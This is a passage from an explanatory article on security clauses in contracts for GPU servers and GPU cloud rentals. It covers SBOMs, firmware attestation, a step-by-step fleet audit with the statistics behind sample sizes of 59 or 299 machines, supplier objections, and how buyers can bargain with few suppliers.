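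| The right to leave without penalty after a serious failure | None, but the provider has a reason to comply | New |

The inventory needs dates because a provider's software changes often. CISA warns that a new SBOM for every change to a cloud service could overwhelm both the provider and the customer, and suggests an API (a way for programs to request data) that captures snapshots. A customer could save a snapshot at the start of each training run. If a maker later announced a flaw in a BMC release, the customer could check whether the run had used affected machines.

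The reinstallation log is only the provider's claim, but a signed report from the DPU, requested with the customer's own nonce, can support it. The provider could send a report from a different card, so the contract should list the serial numbers or device identifiers of the customer's machines.

The health model's testing clause needs one change, because it lets the supplier choose the tester. A GPU customer should ask to approve the tester and to see the scope in advance. A test that covered only the web console, for example, would miss an open BMC network.

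Customers should also avoid a contract that lets the provider block publication. After Nanos and colleagues reported that they could see other customers' endpoints on one provider's network, the provider's marketing team twice asked them to remove or rephrase the sentence. They refused, but a customer bound by a strict confidentiality clause might have had to comply. A fair compromise is to give the provider 90 days to fix a problem before the customer publishes it, the period Nanos and colleagues allowed.

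Frontier AI labs avoid part of the problem by renting whole bare-metal clusters. According to Nanos and colleagues, these labs insist on zero-trust policies and generally give the operator only read access to its own systems. A lab with that much control can use many of the clauses for buyers, while someone who rents one GPU by the hour will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms.

### An audit from delivery to renewal

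Suppose a company buys 500 servers, each with eight GPUs, under a contract that includes the clauses for buyers. The findings are also hypothetical.

1. **Check the signatures on delivery.** The auditor verifies each SBOM and firmware package with a key that the supplier provided when it signed the contract. A key that came with the download would be weaker evidence, since an attacker could have replaced both. The company also runs an acceptance test on every server before it pays. A practice guide from NIST demonstrates how to check that a server's internal parts are genuine, using information that the maker stores in the device. The NSA encourages buyers to put an automated test of this kind in the contract, according to WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities.

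2. **Compare the lists.** The auditor compares each SBOM with the licence notices, the previous release's SBOM and the versions that the machines report. The driver's notices name 32 outside libraries, but the SBOM lists only 29 of them. The auditor sends the supplier the three missing names and asks whether the SBOM or the notices are wrong.

3. **Inspect chosen images.** The auditor starts with the BMC image, which is fairly easy to unpack and would give an attacker extensive control. The boot firmware, the DPU's system and the driver's libraries come next. The auditor also picks one image at random, so that the supplier cannot predict which lists will get a close check. If a licence still forbids the analysis, an outside reviewer with the source code can make the comparison.

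4. **Attest the whole fleet.** A program can request reports from all 4,000 GPUs, so there is no need to sample them. The auditor counts passes, failures and missing results separately. If a GPU in ordinary mode cannot produce a report, the auditor records the result as missing.

5. **Sample machines by hand.** Attestation of the GPU leaves out the host's kernel modules, libcuda and many settings. The auditor draws 59 servers at random and starts each from a clean disk, because a compromised operating system could lie about its own files. The auditor then hashes the driver files and compares them with the SBOM. Separate checks cover the BMC version, the DPU's mode and access to the management network.

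6. **Record the exceptions.** Every difference gets an owner, a deadline and a decision, even if it turns out to be harmless.

7. **Repeat the relevant steps when something changes.** A new driver needs a new comparison. A replacement board needs its own acceptance test, because it may arrive with different firmware from the board it replaced.

The record of exceptions might contain entries like these:

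| Exception | Evidence | Who must act, and when | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The BMC's SBOM has no entry for AMI's code | AMI's name and version in the image | Server maker, ten business days | Corrected SBOM required |
| One GPU fails attestation at index 9 | The signed report | GPU maker, 30 days | No keys or sensitive work until it passes and the maker explains |
| The supplier withholds the VBIOS component list | "Withheld" in the SBOM | GPU maker, next release | Company accepts the risk until renewal |
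| Two sampled servers have an older DPU image | Version and hash | Company's own staff, two days | Update, then check all 500 |

The last entry is the company's own mistake. A supplier audit will probably uncover several of these, and the company should keep them separate so it does not blame the supplier for an update its own staff missed.

At renewal, the company can count the late patches, uncorrected SBOMs and unanswered questions. These counts justify a stricter clause better than a general complaint about transparency would. The company should also compare the new contract's length with the support dates. The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks for 36 months' notice before all support ends. Without such notice, a company could renew a five-year maintenance contract for servers whose firmware will receive updates for only two more years.

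A company that rents machines can follow a similar sequence, with the provider supplying the evidence the company can't collect. The company can also run its own checks. Nanos and colleagues publish a free command-line tool that compares the software on a rented machine with known minimum versions, and they say the check takes a few minutes.

### Why 59 machines, or 299

The sample in step 5 needs to be large enough that a badly maintained fleet is unlikely to pass by luck. Let p be the share of machines that deviate from the SBOM. One machine drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p. In a large fleet, the probability that all n machines in a sample are sound is

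(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the fleet deviates, each draw has a 95% chance of finding a sound machine. For 95% confidence, the probability of a completely clean sample must be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

The auditor rounds up to 59. A fleet with 5% deviating machines would then produce a clean sample only 4.8% of the time. The same calculation for a limit of 1% gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

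which rounds up to 299. For small values of p, dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answers, 60 and 300.

"95% confidence" describes how reliable the method is. If 5% or more of the machines deviated, a sample of 59 would include at least one deviating machine at least 95% of the time. The figure does not mean that 95% of the machines are sound, or that this fleet has a 95% chance of being under the limit.

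The formula treats the fleet as very large. In a fleet of 500, each sound machine the auditor rules out makes the next one drawn slightly more likely to be bad. An exact calculation gives 56 machines for the 5% limit and 225 for the 1% limit. The formula's larger numbers are still safe to use, and for the 5% limit the difference is too small to matter much.

The result depends on several assumptions:

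- The auditor draws from a complete list of machines, and each has the same chance of selection. Taking all the servers in two convenient racks doesn't count, because one technician may have installed everything in those racks.
- Nobody can repair the chosen machines between the selection and the check.
- The auditor has decided in advance what counts as a deviation.
- The check detects every deviation. If it catches only 80% of them, a 5% problem looks like a 4% one, and the auditor needs 74 machines.
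- The server is the unit of counting. The 59 servers contain 472 GPUs, but they are not 472 independent draws.

If one of the 59 machines deviates, the auditor can claim only that fewer than about 8% of machines deviate, rather than fewer than 5%. Replacing the deviating machine with another draw and reporting a clean sample would be cheating.

Sampling is good at catching widespread mistakes, such as a missed update, but bad at catching targeted tampering. If an attacker altered one server out of 500, a sample of 59 would miss it 88% of the time, and even the sample of 299 would miss it 40% of the time. The audit therefore attests every GPU and uses sampling only for the remaining checks.

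A customer who rents 59 machines and finds no deviation cannot apply these figures to the provider's whole fleet, because the provider chose which machines to hand over. The provider might have given a large new customer its best-maintained cluster.

### What suppliers object to

Suppliers may say that an SBOM reveals **trade secrets**. A list of open-source libraries reveals little about how a GPU works, but a competitor could learn something from the names of a maker's own modules or a licensed component. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, addresses a similar problem, which is that many makers of large AI models treat the origin of their training data as a trade secret. The memo recommends keeping the field and recording the missing answer as a "known unknown". A GPU maker could likewise list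 a secret module under a neutral name, with a version and hash, and mark the rest as withheld. The customer could still search for the module's version if a flaw were found.

The fear of helping attackers is stronger for details of unpatched flaws than for component names. Nanos and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders read a public disclosure on the same day. They recommend that GPU clouds join NVIDIA's embargo programme, where members learn about flaws before the public does and can prepare patches. But they also report the view that secrecy achieves little for flaws found with AI, because someone else with the same model has probably found them too.

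A buyer can partly address this objection by offering to protect the SBOMs. SBOMs for 500 servers, with a record of which machines are behind on updates, would be valuable to an attacker, so suppliers have good reason to ask where the buyer will store them and who will have access.

**Cost** is harder to assess, because neither model contract gives a figure. A supplier that builds its software automatically can probably add an SBOM to each release cheaply. It will spend more on independent reviews and on tracing code that engineers copied years ago. But the supplier needs much of this information anyway to meet its duties under EU law and, from March 2027, to get its Windows drivers signed. A buyer can reduce the cost by asking for a source code review only of the releases it plans to install.

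Suppliers may also worry about liability for honest mistakes. If every omission is a breach, their lawyers have a reason to mark more fields as "unknown" and promise less. The concern seems fair, since SBOM generators are poor at detecting copied C code. A penalty-free correction period, as in the graduated clause, would help. The supplier would still be liable for ignoring a correction request or knowingly giving a false answer.

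Alrich (2022) objected more broadly that detailed SBOM terms were premature. Alrich supported mentioning SBOMs in contracts, but expected their widespread distribution and use to take five to ten years, and wanted a few more years of experience after that before anyone wrote real contract language. CISA's 2026 rules have since settled many questions about what an SBOM should contain, but Alrich's caution still partly applies to firmware, because nobody has measured how accurate makers' lists are. A contract can reasonably require a complete list and prompt corrections, but there is no evidence to support a guarantee of 99% accuracy.

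### Bargaining with few suppliers

Few companies make the GPUs that large AI projects use, so a small customer cannot easily threaten to go elsewhere. Buyers in the electric power industry face a similar problem. EEI's model quotes guidance on the US power grid's security rules, according to which getting specific controls into a contract "may not be feasible".

A buyer has more bargaining power over server makers than over the GPU maker. Several companies build servers around the same GPUs, so a buyer can ask each of them for SBOMs of the BMC and boot firmware and favour the one with the best answer. Only the GPU maker can provide SBOMs for the VBIOS and the GSP firmware, whichever server the buyer chooses. Customers who rent have more choice of provider than of chip, so they could, for example, reject a provider that refuses to reinstall its DPUs.

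The largest customers can demand much more. In July 2025, the Pentagon issued a memo setting out requirements for Golden Dome, its missile defence programme. *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that vendors will have to supply a complete bill of materials covering software, firmware, hardware and even raw materials. It adds that SBOM requirements were not yet widespread in government solicitations. The memo does not show what suppliers have delivered.

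Smaller buyers can pool their demands. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's project began in 2020 with 50 participants, including group purchasing organisations, which negotiate on behalf of many hospitals. Manufacturers also took part, so both sides had in effect already negotiated the resulting contract. People downloaded the first version about 1,500 times, though that doesn't show how many contracts used it. GPU buyers could do something similar through OCP, where cloud companies and hardware makers already write common security requirements.

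Under the health model, when a supplier can't comply yet, the parties also agree on what it can provide now, a schedule for the rest, and dates to review progress. For GSP firmware, a GPU maker might supply component names at signing, versions within six months, and the link to the reference manifest within two years. This is weaker than immediate compliance, but it gives the buyer a date after which a missing version number is a breach.

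A buyer who can win only one or two clauses should choose those that provide what public sources can't. The best candidate is a clause requiring the supplier to disclose the versions of libraries inside closed firmware, followed by one permitting binary analysis. A clause requiring notice of exploited flaws matters less, since CISA publishes many of these flaws in its catalogue.

### What demand from buyers can achieve

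Friedman and Leiserson argue that buyers and regulators can start by asking for less than a full bill of materials. A producer should know what is in its products, be able to answer questions about risks, and record what it does not know. They cite the payment card industry's security standard, which requires an inventory of the third-party components in custom software but does not prescribe its format or require anyone to share it.

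A buyer whose GPU maker refuses to hand over an SBOM can fall back on the memo's sample contract language, which requires an inventory good enough for a "timely assessment" of newly discovered vulnerabilities. The buyer could add a deadline. For example, if researchers announced a flaw in Mbed TLS, the maker would have two business days to say which of its firmware releases contained the affected version. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's model contract adds a useful requirement that suppliers guarantee their answers to security questions are complete and accurate.

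Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge a serious weakness in the fallback. If the inventory stays inside the company, customers have to take the company's word that it exists and is good enough. They also have to ask separately about every flaw. The memo therefore treats an internal inventory as a step towards a list that customers receive.

It also warns against demanding such lists before the industry agrees on what they must contain. Each customer might ask for different fields, and suppliers might oppose the requirements altogether because they would have to present the same data in many ways. The memo recommends that buyers, suppliers and others agree on a common specification while governments set a timetable for requiring it.

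The memo covers bills of materials for AI systems, which also include models and datasets, but not hardware. Its warning about fragmentation applies less to drivers and firmware, because CISA's 2026 edition already provides a common minimum set of fields for software. Server buyers can avoid most of the fragmentation by asking for those fields unchanged. The link to reference manifests has no agreed format yet, so buyers who want it should try to settle on the same wording.

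Friedman and Leiserson give two reasons why bills of materials suit contracts. It is fairly easy to tell whether one exists and is well-formed, and a difference between the list and the product can be a breach of contract "on its face". The first reason gives little assurance about firmware, since an almost empty SBOM can be well-formed. The second is stronger, because a buyer who finds Mbed TLS in firmware whose SBOM omits it would not have to prove that the omission caused harm. But someone has to find the library first, so requiring an SBOM in the contract does little for a buyer who never inspects the firmware.

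Some evidence from GPU clouds suggests that customer pressure works. When providers were slow to respond to their findings or argued with them, Nanos and colleagues told the providers' current and prospective customers and investors. By their own account, this led to a good outcome in every case.
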